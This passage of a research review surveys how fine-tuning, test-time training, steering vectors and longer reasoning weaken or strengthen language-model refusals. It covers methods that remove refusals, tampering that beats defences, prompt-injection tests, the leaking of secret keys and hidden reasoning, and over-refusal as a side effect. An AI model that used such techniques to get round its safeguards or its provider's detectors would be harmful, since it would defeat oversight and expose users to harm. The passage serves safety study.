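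Han and Takahashi grouped 15 public benchmarks, with 12,538 prompts, into four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. The safety score is the share of harmful requests that the model does not fulfil, and the cyber score is the share of requests for hacking help that it does not fulfil. The other two scores measure how often the model accepts harmless requests and how well it does on general knowledge and reasoning. The table gives the average change from each group's original safety-trained model.

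| Change in score, in points | Llama group | Qwen group |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | −4.9 | +0.7 |
| Cyber | −4.8 | −2.3 |
| Accepting harmless requests | +2.6 | −20.1 |
| General ability | −9.5 | −9.2 |
| Average of the four | −4.2 | −7.7 |

The Llama group became somewhat less safe and a little more willing to answer harmless questions. The Qwen group kept its average safety but began refusing harmless requests far more often. In both groups, general ability fell more than safety did, so fine-tuning for one job can damage many things at once.

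Individual models differed widely from the averages. One of the eight Llama relatives is the base model, which never had the original's safety training and scored 17.5 points lower on safety. Without it, the average fall in safety is about 3.1 points. Another version lost 14.2 points, while one called Vikhr-Instruct gained 6.2. In the Qwen group, a coding model lost 13.5 points and a function-calling model gained 18.5, so they largely cancel out in the average. The function-calling model's acceptance of harmless requests also fell by 29.7 points, so it had probably become more reluctant in general.

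These models also aren't typical downloads, because Han and Takahashi chose ones with good documentation and deliberately included some that their makers had trained on harmful data or stripped of refusals. Three AI judges scored the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of about 276,000 items. Given this selection and disagreement, an average shift of three or five points is weak evidence. Individual swings of 13 to 18 points in opposite directions are harder to attribute to the judges. They support the modest conclusion that someone who downloads a fine-tuned model can't infer its safety from the original's or from the average for its family.

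Results for two further groups of larger models were just as uneven. Four relatives of Llama-3.1-8B gained 1.4 points on safety and lost 8.4 on cyber. Four relatives of Qwen3.5-27B lost 2.3 on safety and stayed level on cyber.

### A patch that strengthens refusal

Han and Takahashi also built a repair that requires no training. They run harmful and harmless prompts through the original safety-trained model, average its internal activity for each set, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction of the kind used in steering vectors. They then make a small, lasting edit to the weights of a fine-tuned model that strengthens its activity along that direction. The same patch can be applied to every model derived from the same original, and the user can remove it.

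In the Llama group, the main version of the patch raised the safety score by 8.5 points to 59.3, above the original model's 55.8. The cyber score rose by 2.9, general ability stayed the same, and acceptance of harmless requests fell by 2.1. Across all four scores, the patch recovered a little over half of what was lost in fine-tuning.

The patch recovered about a third for the Qwen group, nearly all of it in the safety and cyber scores. The group's main problem was over-refusal, which the patch worsened by another 1.9 points, as one would expect from a tool that makes models refuse more. A cruder version had the starkest trade-off, raising the Qwen group's cyber score by 26.8 points but lowering its acceptance of harmless requests by 21.8. On the 27-billion-weight models, the main version raised safety by 5.6 points but lowered acceptance by 7.6, leaving the overall average slightly lower.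 The averages of three of the eight Llama models also fell.

Some of the side effects may be avoidable. The main version's harmless set includes harmless prompts that look suspicious, so the subtraction may make the model less likely to answer them. Han and Takahashi used everyday instructions instead and retested two models in which the patch had lowered acceptance. In one, a loss of 4.8 points became a gain of 1.2, and in the other, a loss of 4.2 became a gain of 4.5.

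They warn that someone could invert the patch's sign and use it to weaken refusals, so they plan to release the patches in stages, after a review for misuse. They did not measure how well an inverted patch would work. Anyone who can attach a patch can already change the model's weights in other ways, so the added danger is probably small for models that are already public.

### Updating the weights for one request

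Fine-tuning normally happens before a model is deployed. In test-time training, the software instead updates the weights for a single request, generates the answer and then discards the update. Researchers use this to improve performance on hard reasoning problems. In its simplest form, the model trains only on the text of the user's question.

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, tested how test-time training affects refusals. They gave seven open-weight models 50 harmful requests, drew ten answers to each, and counted a request as fulfilled if at least one answer was harmful. Training on the plain request, without any harmful answers, raised the average share of requests fulfilled from 4% to 17%. The share rose from 2% to as much as 24% for Llama 3 8B, and from 2% to 38% for Qwen2.5 7B.

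The rates look high because they count the worst of ten answers. If every answer carried the same independent risk, a rate of 17% would mean that slightly under 2% of single answers were harmful. The effect is also erratic. Gemma 7B's rate rose from 10% to 18% after one update, then fell to 6% after two. The two largest models changed little: Llama 3 70B started at 4% and never went above 8%, and Qwen3 32B never went above its initial 2%. Plain-request training also had no effect when Antonelli and colleagues ran it on Qwen3 8B and the much larger gpt-oss-120b through a commercial fine-tuning service. Harmless test-time training therefore does seem to weaken refusals, but only to a limited extent and mostly in small models. Users who deliberately misused the training by choosing what the model trained on overcame the refusals of both large and small models.

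A model trained on one short text can start producing gibberish or repeat an agreeable opening without saying anything further. Antonelli and colleagues gave 50 such outputs to a standard AI judge, which labelled them all harmful. Adding these outputs to 300 answers that people had already rated lowered the judge's accuracy from 91% to 78%. A second check for meaningless text raised the accuracy to 92.3%, and the rates above count only answers that pass this check. Earlier studies of weight changes that relied on a single judge may have overstated the harm by counting meaningless outputs as harmful.

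They also propose a detector for providers. The provider keeps a private list of harmful questions, each with the opening of a harmful answer, and measures the probability the model gives those openings before and after each update. If the openings have become much more probable, the provider blocks the request. In tests on four models, the detector caught every harmful update and wrongly flagged at most 2% of harmless ones. But the harmful updates used harmful examples, so the results don't show whether the detector would catch the milder erosion from a plain request. Antonelli and colleagues expect that an attacker who guessed the list could evade the detector.

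The training material used in the update also matters. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Khattar, Rashid and colleagues, 2026) studied a related method in which changes accumulate over a stream of questions. The model answers each question many times, and the software rewards the answers that agree with the majority. After training on competition mathematics alone, the harmful compliance rates of five small models mostly stayed within a few points of their starting values. When Khattar and colleagues mixed in 50 harmless prompts that asked the model to follow instructions, the rate rose in all three models they report. They attribute this to the method strengthening whatever a model already does most often. A model rewarded for following instructions becomes more likely to follow harmful ones, much as the furniture shop's chatbot did.

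The same mechanism can improve safety. When the stream included harmful requests that a model already tended to refuse, the model refused even more often. One small Qwen model's compliance with such requests fell from 41% to 3%, but its mathematics improved less than it would have otherwise.

### Training refusals to last

Tamper-resistant training tries, before a model is released, to make its refusals survive later changes to its weights. One prominent method, TAR, simulates attempts to fine-tune the model for harm and trains it to stay safe afterwards.

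Papers proposing such methods commonly claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training updates, but outside testers usually need only several hundred to overcome them, according to a review by Casper and colleagues cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). *TamperBench* introduces a common test to settle such disputes. The test puts models through nine kinds of modification, searches for the most damaging version of each, and scores the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 according to how compliant, specific and convincing they are. A modification counts only if the model keeps at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, since a model too damaged to be useful would pose little danger.

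For each of the 21 open-weight models, including five that already had special defences, at least one modification raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Smaller trials with models of 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results, so larger models were no better protected here, unlike in the plain-request tests by Antonelli and colleagues.

Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions. TAR did best against deliberate tampering, but it only lowered the average score of one Llama model from 0.85 to 0.79 and made no difference to two other models. A version that TAR's developers released lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its accuracy on the knowledge test was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

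Weaker tampering was easier to stop. When the training was short and contained only a small share of harmful material, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3-8B's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against full-strength tampering, every setting of Booster left the score at 0.82 or higher. Another defence, CRL, lowered the score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but did nothing against malicious fine-tuning. Most customers who weaken a model would do so by accident, so these methods may be worth having as protection against that. A determined person with the weights can get past all of them, and may not even need to fine-tune. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that well-known methods simpler than fine-tuning also defeat models with this kind of protection.

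### Leaving the knowledge out

Tamper-resistant training tries to block access to something the model knows. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the pretraining data, so that the model never learns it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried this with biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their filter searched every document for suspicious terms. The strict version removed every document with two or more of these terms, about 8% of the total. The milder version passed those documents to a small model for a closer look. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

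Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and tested them on questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the harder version of the test, models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. They had as much general knowledge as a model trained on the unfiltered data.

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back. Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 updates on roughly 300 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times what the safeguards added after training could withstand. Harmless fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous topics, but had no effect on the filtered models. This is a much stronger result than any in *TamperBench*. The barrier is still modest in money and time. The 10,000 updates took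 about 17 hours on two high-end chips, though the models were far smaller than the best open-weight ones. Anyone trying to restore the knowledge would also have to find the missing material, which may be the greater obstacle.

When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it without difficulty. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. Filtering also does not prevent harms that require no rare knowledge, such as insulting customers or giving away their addresses.

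Later studies cast doubt on how durable filtering is. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026) re-examined the *Deep Ignorance* models. It rearranged some of their weights without changing their output, then repeated a fine-tuning test. After this change, the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse. This suggests that part of the original advantage came from how the weights happened to be arranged, and only the rest from missing knowledge. The finding covers one set of models and a limited amount of fine-tuning.

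Another October paper, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), tested filtering in models that predict the properties of proteins. Removing viral data from the pretraining data lowered a three-billion-weight model's score for ranking viral proteins by 0.116, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. After fine-tuning on a mixture of viral and other measurements, the model still scored 0.063 below an unfiltered model fine-tuned the same way. Training it on the withheld data before fine-tuning closed the gap.

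Models trained on data with dangerous material filtered out still need to refuse dangerous requests, because a user can supply the missing facts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that such models could identify the filtered subject almost as well as ordinary models. Removing individual tokens from the training data made it easier to teach the model to refuse questions on that subject, while removing whole documents made it harder.

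The newest work, *DETER* (2026), published in November, describes a way of suppressing dangerous knowledge during pretraining. It measures durability by how much fine-tuning a model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one. It also adjusts the fine-tuning to be as effective as possible, because earlier research had found that stronger fine-tuning could substantially reduce the durability that developers reported.

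## Steering a model's internal activity and what it does to safety

Steering a model's internal activity while it generates text can weaken its refusals without changing its weights. As with fine-tuning, this can happen by accident, and most of the evidence from 2026 concerns developers who were trying to make a model more useful.

### How a steering vector is made

Suppose the furniture shop wants its chatbot to sound more cheerful. A developer runs some cheerful replies and some neutral ones through the model, averages the lists of numbers that represent each set, and subtracts:

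steering vector = average for cheerful replies − average for neutral replies

While the chatbot writes, the software adds the vector to the model's activity:

new activity = old activity + strength × steering vector

If the first number in the list averages 0.8 for cheerful replies and 0.2 for neutral ones, the first number in the vector is the difference, 0.6. At a strength of 1, the software adds 0.6 to the first number in the list. At −1 it subtracts 0.6, which should make the chatbot gloomier.

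The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as talk of sofas, but the vector keeps every average difference between them, including differences the developer never noticed. If the cheerful replies also agree to more customer requests, the vector will push the chatbot towards agreeing more often too.

A vector can also represent refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the internal activity of 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion weights, on harmful and harmless requests. They found one "refusal direction" in each model. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about the health benefits of yoga, and removing it made them stop refusing harmful ones.

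### Both signs have honest uses

A developer can make a model more cautious by pushing it towards refusal, as Han and Takahashi's patch does through the weights. Pushing it away from refusal is also useful, because it can reduce over-refusal.

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested five ways of steering models with up to eight billion weights to reduce over-refusal. All five worked, and the models kept their general abilities and still refused most plainly harmful requests. But the models became much easier to manipulate with prompts designed to get round refusals, even when Goyal and Daumé built the steering vectors to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

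A developer who tested only plain requests would therefore have seen a clear improvement. Goyal and Daumé list 12 earlier papers on steering, and none had tested whether safety held up against manipulative prompts. They found a similar weakness in a second use of steering, which makes a model rely on a supplied document instead of its own memory. The steered models followed the document more faithfully, but they were also misled more often by irrelevant or misleading text.

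### Harmless steering that made models less safe

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a developer steers a model to make it more useful without ever showing it a harmful example. They built two kinds of steering vector for three open-weight models.

The first kind pushes a model towards compliance. Xiong and colleagues paired each of 100 harmless instructions with an agreeable reply and a refusal, and extracted the main direction that separated the two. They took this procedure from conditional activation steering, a method by Lee and colleagues that produces vectors for strengthening refusal. Xiong and colleagues reversed this safety method, for a legitimate purpose, by flipping the vector's sign.

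The second kind makes a model answer in JSON, a strict text format that other software can read. The furniture shop might want this so its stock system can process orders. Xiong and colleagues compared 400 requests with and without an instruction to use JSON, such as "List 3 fruits" and "List 3 fruits in JSON format", and averaged the difference.

Both vectors did their intended job. The table also shows how often each model refused harmful requests from SorryBench, a test of refusals.

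| | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused, unsteered | 9% | 2% | 18% |
| Harmless requests refused, compliance vector | 6% | 0% | 1% |
| Valid JSON, unsteered | 61% | 63% | 69% |
| Valid JSON, JSON vector | 74% | 69% | 81% |
| Harmful requests refused, unsteered | 85% | 25% | 85% |
| Harmful requests refused, compliance vector | 79% | 11% | 53% |
| Harmful requests refused, JSON vector | 75% | 23% | 70% |

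Xiong and colleagues also sent the models 400 undisguised harmful requests from another test, HarmBench. Both vectors raised the harmful compliance rate of all three models. The compliance vector had the largest effect, raising Llama-3-8B's rate from 2% to 38.5%. The JSON vector, which has nothing to do with safety, raised Llama-2-7B's rate from 0% to 11.5%. Steering also made automated attempts to get round refusals succeed more often.

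The tradeoff was worst for Llama-3-8B. It had refused only two of the 100 harmless test requests beforehand, so the developer gained almost nothing for a large loss of safety. Gemma-7B's developer would at least have fixed a real over-refusal problem.

Some of these figures are uncertain. In the table, the unsteered Llama-3-8B refused only 25% of the SorryBench requests, but the figure was 86% according to a second automated judge, which fits better with the model's 2% compliance rate on HarmBench. Compliance steering reduced refusals by both judges' counts, though by different amounts. By the second judge's count, they fell from 86% to 30%.

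Xiong and colleagues also chose the strength of the compliance vector partly to get a low refusal rate on harmful questions. A careful developer would not do that, so the compliance results may overstate the damage steering usually does to safety. They set the JSON vector's strength with a formula, so its results are better evidence that steering for a harmless purpose can weaken safety.

### Why the damage happens

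Xiong and colleagues' first explanation builds on Qi and colleagues' finding that refusals depend mainly on a reply's opening words. They compared the probabilities that steered and unsteered models gave to each token of 125 harmful replies written by another model. The gap was widest over the first few tokens and then levelled off. Steering that makes a model more likely to open with "Sure", or with the bracket that begins a JSON answer, also makes it less likely to open with "I cannot".

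Their second explanation concerns how the model represents the request. They found that a simple classifier could tell harmful requests from harmless ones with high accuracy by looking at the model's internal activity. Suppose, as a simplification, that the model computes a harmfulness score in this way and refuses any request that scores above 5. Steering shifts every score by the same amount:

new score = old score + strength × overlap of the vector with the harmfulness direction

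A request that scores 8 has a safety margin of 3. If a vector lowers all scores by 2, the model still refuses the request, but the margin is only 1, and a little clever rewording may be enough to remove it. If the vector lowers scores by 4, the model answers the request even without rewording. This would explain why Goyal and Daumé's models passed the ordinary test but failed the harder one, since their margins could have shrunk without disappearing.

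The direct evidence that the margin shrinks is weaker. Xiong and colleagues drew a two-dimensional map of the model's activity, with a line separating harmful from harmless requests. The compliance vector moved 60.8% of harmful requests to the harmless side, and the JSON vector moved 58.2%. They caution that the map is only illustrative because it reduces thousands of dimensions to two. Crossing the line is also a poor guide to the model's behavior, since the two vectors moved nearly equal shares of requests, but the compliance vector reduced Llama-3-8B's refusals on SorryBench by 14 points and the JSON vector by only 2.

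A simple change to the examples used to build the vector removed most of the damage. Xiong and colleagues built a new vector for Llama-3-8B from 50 harmless requests with agreeable replies and 50 harmful requests with refusals. The model complied with 4% of harmful requests when unsteered, 36% with the original compliance vector and 5% with the new one. The new vector still reduced refusals of harmless requests, but only from 2% to 1%. Gemma-7B would have been a better test because it refused far more harmless requests.

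### Vectors taken from badly trained models

A steering vector can do broader damage if it comes from a model with harmful training. Earlier research found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which is called emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector could transfer this behaviour to a model without that training. They ran the same coding requests through a model before and after such fine-tuning, averaged the difference in internal activity, and added that average to the original model's activity.

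Cao and colleagues tested the vector on six models, and it made all of them less safe. Before steering, the models gave coherent harmful answers to at most 3% of 313 harmful requests. With steering, that rose to between 11% and 58%. For one of the models, they also made vectors from fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, with similar results. At very high strengths the harmful answers disappeared, but only because the model was writing nonsense.

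As a control, Cao and colleagues made a vector from fine-tuning on secure code. The model steered with it gave no harmful answers, and nearly all its replies were coherent. They conclude that steering is not inherently unsafe and that the danger depends on how the vector is made. People can't tell where a vector came from by looking at its numbers, so anyone who reuses another person's vector has to test it, as they would a downloaded scorer.

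Cao and colleagues also argue that steering causes more misalignment than the fine-tuning it came from. For Qwen3.5-27B, the misalignment rate was 23.3% with steering and 19.8% with fine-tuning. That 3.5-point gap means little, because a separate experiment in the same paper, apparently with the same steering settings, gave 33.5%. The gap was much wider for some other models, including Qwen2.5-32B, where the rate was 57.5% with steering and 21.7% with fine-tuning.

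### Predicting which vectors do damage

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) proposed measuring how far a steering vector overlaps with the refusal direction, to help developers judge whether the vector is dangerous before they use it. The usual measure of overlap is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

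Researchers steered six models, with 3 to 32 billion weights, towards traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests, either plain or with simple wording added to discourage refusal. Depending on the trait, steering raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. With plain requests, the change was usually less than 15 points.

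The traits' meanings did not reliably predict their effects. Steering towards hostility to LGBTQ rights generally made models comply with fewer harmful requests, and it also made the Qwen models refuse more harmless ones. That vector points partly along the refusal direction, while the self-awareness vector points partly against it. In five of the six models, overlap with the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in how much different vectors changed harmful compliance, but in the smallest model it accounted for 2%. These figures come from the added wording that showed the effect most clearly.

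When Li and colleagues removed the overlap with the refusal direction from the steering vector, the vector's effect on harmful compliance typically shrank by only 15% to 25% in the larger models. The overlap therefore seems to be a good warning sign but a small part of the cause. They suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, and that later stages of the model may recreate the part they removed.

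In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues measured how steering three models towards each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours. On average, each steering vector significantly changed 22 to 33 behaviours besides its target. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction did not usefully predict its effect on refusal, which also casts doubt on using that similarity as a warning sign.

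The disagreement may be smaller than it looks. Ong and colleagues checked the refusal direction for only some behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, and their prompts did not include attempts to get round refusals. Li and colleagues' prediction failed in their smallest model, which had three billion weights, so it may hold only in larger models. Nobody has yet repeated both tests on the same models.

Ong and colleagues also point out that any measure of similarity is limited because A is always as similar to B as B is to A, while steering towards A can affect B differently from how steering towards B affects A. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Their own forecasting method estimates how a vector's effect will change as it passes through later stages of the model. For the side effects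 it predicted to be largest, it was right about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The method is therefore useful for deciding what to test first, but too unreliable to replace testing.

### Removing the damaging part

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026), who had both worked on the March study of overlap, used a program to search for the direction whose removal would best restore safety. They no longer assumed that this was the known refusal direction. They call the method constrained ablation for safe steering (CAST), an acronym it shares with the unrelated conditional activation steering.

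Once the program has found a direction r, the correction is one line:

corrected vector = v − (r · v) r

Here v is the original steering vector, r has a length of 1, and r · v is how far v extends in the direction of r. For example, if v is a walk of three kilometres east and one north, and r points north, then r · v is 1. Subtracting that one kilometre north leaves three kilometres east.

The program looks for an r that meets three requirements. With the corrected vector, the model should refuse harmful requests at least as readily as it did before steering, still show the trait the developer wanted, and refuse no more harmless requests than the unsteered model does. The first requirement is the goal of the search, and the other two are limits. Whenever a candidate breaks a limit, the program increases the penalty for doing so and continues searching.

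Li and Kasneci tested vectors for self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). The table shows harmful compliance rates averaged over the three traits and seven ways of presenting a request, with the rate for the worst single combination in brackets.

| Harmful compliance: mean (worst) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
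| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the learned direction left both Qwen models safer on average than they had been without steering, and Llama almost as safe. Removing the known refusal direction helped much less.

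The rates are high because six of the seven presentations were attempts to get round refusals. For plain requests, the original vectors raised harmful compliance by only 0.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 1.4 in Qwen2.5-14B, but by 8 in Llama. The correction therefore mattered most when someone tried to manipulate the model. It also worked against three kinds of manipulation that Li and Kasneci had not used in the search, so it is probably more general than a defence against particular prompts.

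The corrected vectors mostly kept their intended effect. On average, they changed the target trait 105% as much as the originals did in Qwen2.5-7B, 88% as much in Qwen2.5-14B and 113% as much in Llama. Some figures may exceed 100% partly because the general form of the method stretches a corrected vector back to its original length, which would strengthen whatever remains. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests hardly changed. Llama refused harmless requests that look suspicious up to about four percentage points more often with the corrected vectors than with the originals, but its refusal rate stayed close to its unsteered rate.

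Li and Kasneci describe the damaging part as separable from the useful part, but their other tests suggest that the separation must be done carefully. When they dropped the limit on false refusals for Llama's corrigibility vector, refusals of harmless requests rose 13 points above the unsteered rate. Without either limit, they rose by 50 points, and the model became less corrigible than it was without steering. Removing two directions from Qwen2.5-7B's power-seeking vector instead of one made the model slightly safer but cut the intended effect by more than half.

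They also found that changing a vector's sign did not always reverse its effect on safety. In the Qwen models, adding the original vectors generally weakened refusals and subtracting them strengthened refusals. In Llama, both adding and subtracting them could make the model less safe, so a developer can't assume that subtracting a harmful vector will make a model safer.

Results from three models in two families, with 7 to 14 billion weights, are enough to show that steering doesn't inevitably make a model less safe, but not that a correction exists for every vector or every model. Li and Kasneci chose the traits that were easiest to steer, and the models date from 2024. Within the Qwen family, the March study found that the same overlap with the refusal direction had a larger effect in larger models, so a correction that works at 14 billion weights could leave more damage in a model many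 times that size.

The compliance vector that Xiong and colleagues used is probably the hardest case, and Li and Kasneci did not test it. Self-awareness and refusal are different, so it makes sense that a program can remove one and keep the other. A compliance vector, however, works by reducing refusals, so a correction would have to separate refusals of harmless requests from refusals of harmful ones. Xiong and colleagues' mixed vector suggests that this is possible for plain requests, but Goyal and Daumé's attempts left models easier to manipulate.

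## Whether more computation per answer makes a model safer

A developer can use more computation on each answer, through longer reasoning or more drafts, without editing the model's weights or internal activity. Longer reasoning can change how likely an answer is to be harmful. Each extra draft is as likely to be harmful as the first, so the effect of producing more drafts depends on who chooses among them.

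### Checking a request before answering

Early chat models began their reply as soon as they had read the request. Qi and colleagues found that these models' safety depended heavily on whether the first few words of the reply were a refusal. Before replying, a reasoning model can use intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, to work out what the user wants and whether its developer's rules allow it.

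In December 2024, OpenAI described deliberative alignment, a way to train models to do this. The developer trains the model on the text of its safety policies and on examples of reasoning that applies them. If a customer asked the furniture shop's chatbot for someone else's address, a model trained this way might reason that the address is private and that its policy forbids sharing it, then decline.

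*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) includes a chain of thought from an OpenAI model that had to multiply 66 by 53. The prompt began with a block of text that repeatedly gave 42 as the correct answer, along with an instruction to ignore the block. In its chain of thought, the model first stated its task as giving a correct answer that complied with OpenAI's policies. It then raised 42 as a possible answer, identified it as coming from the text it was supposed to ignore, and calculated the right answer, 3,498.

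### Longer reasoning in OpenAI's models

Zaremba and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, ran many such tests on o1-preview and o1-mini, two of the company's first reasoning models. They varied only how much the models reasoned, and did not train them to resist the attacks. Success was easy to check on arithmetic problems, where the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer. Attackers succeeded more often when they could add more text, but for any fixed amount of text, their success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer.

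In another test, the models had to answer a factual question from a web page in which the researchers had planted instructions to output a particular word. Planting instructions in material that a model reads is called prompt injection. In most settings, the models ignored the planted instructions every time when they did enough reasoning.

Attacks sometimes worked better when the model did a little reasoning than when it did almost none. When the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, the model needed some reasoning to do the multiplication, so the attack became more successful and then less successful as reasoning increased.

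Forty human testers also tried to make o1-preview break its rules on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. The model ran at five levels of reasoning effort, and the testers didn't know which. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers tried those prompts at the other four levels.

| Reasoning effort | Prompts from other levels that worked | Average attempts per success |
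|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (highest) | 19% | 22.6 |

Testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest. The three middle levels were about equally hard to beat, and with only 20 successes per level, small differences mean little. Extra reasoning mostly delayed these testers. A person willing to try 11 times may well be willing to try 23, and nearly a fifth of the prompts that worked elsewhere still worked at the highest level.

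Zaremba and colleagues stress several exceptions. In the most important one, an automated attacker reworded harmful requests and succeeded within a few attempts, however long the models reasoned. The rewording often removed the harmful purpose and left a question that OpenAI's policies allowed the model to answer, but the grader still compared the answer with the original request and counted the answer as a failure. The researchers compare the model to a judge, who can use more time to apply a clear law to an unusual case but not to settle what an ambiguous law means.

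Some prompts also made the models reason less than usual, which made o1-mini much easier to manipulate and had a smaller effect on o1-preview. Providers can at least monitor for unusually short reasoning. At every effort level except the lowest, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than in the typical case, apparently because the models had got stuck in unproductive loops. So although raising the effort level makes a model safer on average, an unusually long chain of thought is no evidence that a particular answer is safe.

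### The same question in open models

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They set the length of the reasoning directly, with limits from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model began to finish early, the software added the word "Wait" to make it continue. When the model reached the limit, the software made it answer.

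Longer reasoning helped a great deal against prompt injection. QwQ-32B, a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, ignored planted instructions about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% of the time with 16,000. When users tried to extract a secret key from its instructions, its success rate at protecting the key also rose from around 60% to 80% with longer reasoning.

The models' refusal rates for harmful requests, however, changed little with more reasoning. Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of these requests whether it had 100 tokens to reason with or 16,000.

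The wording of the test probably explains much of the contrast. In the prompt injection test, Wu and colleagues told the models not to follow any instructions in the document, and longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to notice and apply this rule. The harmful requests came with no such rule, and Wu and colleagues suggest that many were ambiguous. If this is right, the furniture shop would benefit more from longer reasoning if it first gave its chatbot clear written rules about customers' addresses.

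### When other people can read the reasoning

These results cover only the final answers. When Wu and colleagues checked the chains of thought for the same failures, they found the opposite trend. For R1-Qwen-14B, the share of chains that passed the prompt injection test fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. Its score for protecting secret keys fell by roughly 60%, and scores on harmful requests fell by 20% to 40% across the models.

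Their explanation is that every extra token is another chance for something forbidden to appear. If each token has the same small probability p of being a slip, then for a chain of L tokens:

P(at least one slip) = 1 − (1 − p)^L

If each token has a one in 10,000 chance of being a slip, a chain of 100 tokens has a 1% chance of containing one, and a chain of 16,000 tokens has an 80% chance. In real text, the probability varies from token to token. But reasoning for longer can't remove a slip that has already appeared, so the chance that the chain contains one can only stay the same or grow.

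How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who plants an instruction in a document usually wants to change the model's final answer, so they gain little if the instruction affects only the reasoning. But an attacker who wants a secret key or detailed instructions for a crime can use them just as well if they appear in the reasoning instead of the answer.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning. Wu and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally hid their models' reasoning from users, while xAI showed it to customers who used Grok through its API. Hiding the reasoning is only a partial solution. In one public contest, participants got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal hidden reasoning at least ten times each in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

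A model that can use tools while it reasons can also affect things outside itself during hidden reasoning. Wu and colleagues simulated this with models that had no real tools. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens, the share of cases in which a Phi-4 reasoning model avoided unsafe tool calls fell from 100% to about 87%.

### Harm that takes work to recognise

The harmful requests in Wu and colleagues' study stated their purpose openly. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), Fu, Shahgir and colleagues studied requests whose harmful purpose becomes clear only when a model combines information from different parts of a document. They tested 15 models and used another AI model to judge whether each answer fulfilled that purpose.

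The models gave a safe response 95% of the time on average when a 64,000-token document contained the whole request in one place, but only 42% of the time when the information was scattered. At their standard settings, the models ranged from 6% for Gemini 3 Flash to 78% for GPT-5.2.

Fu and colleagues then varied the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b. In the longest documents, 12% of its responses to scattered requests were safe at low effort, 40% at medium and 63% at high. Without the surrounding document, the shares were 72%, 91% and 92%. The reasoning was more than twice as long at high effort as at medium, so for short requests the developer would use much more computation for almost no gain in safety.

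Results from the smaller gpt-oss-20b suggest that extra reasoning helps mainly by making the model recognise harm. At low effort, in documents of 16,000 tokens, the model combined the information without recognising the result as harmful in 73% of cases. In another 20%, it gave a warning but complied anyway. At high effort, these shares fell to 13% and 10%. Fu and colleagues caution that they only observed the chains of thought, so better recognition may not be the whole explanation.

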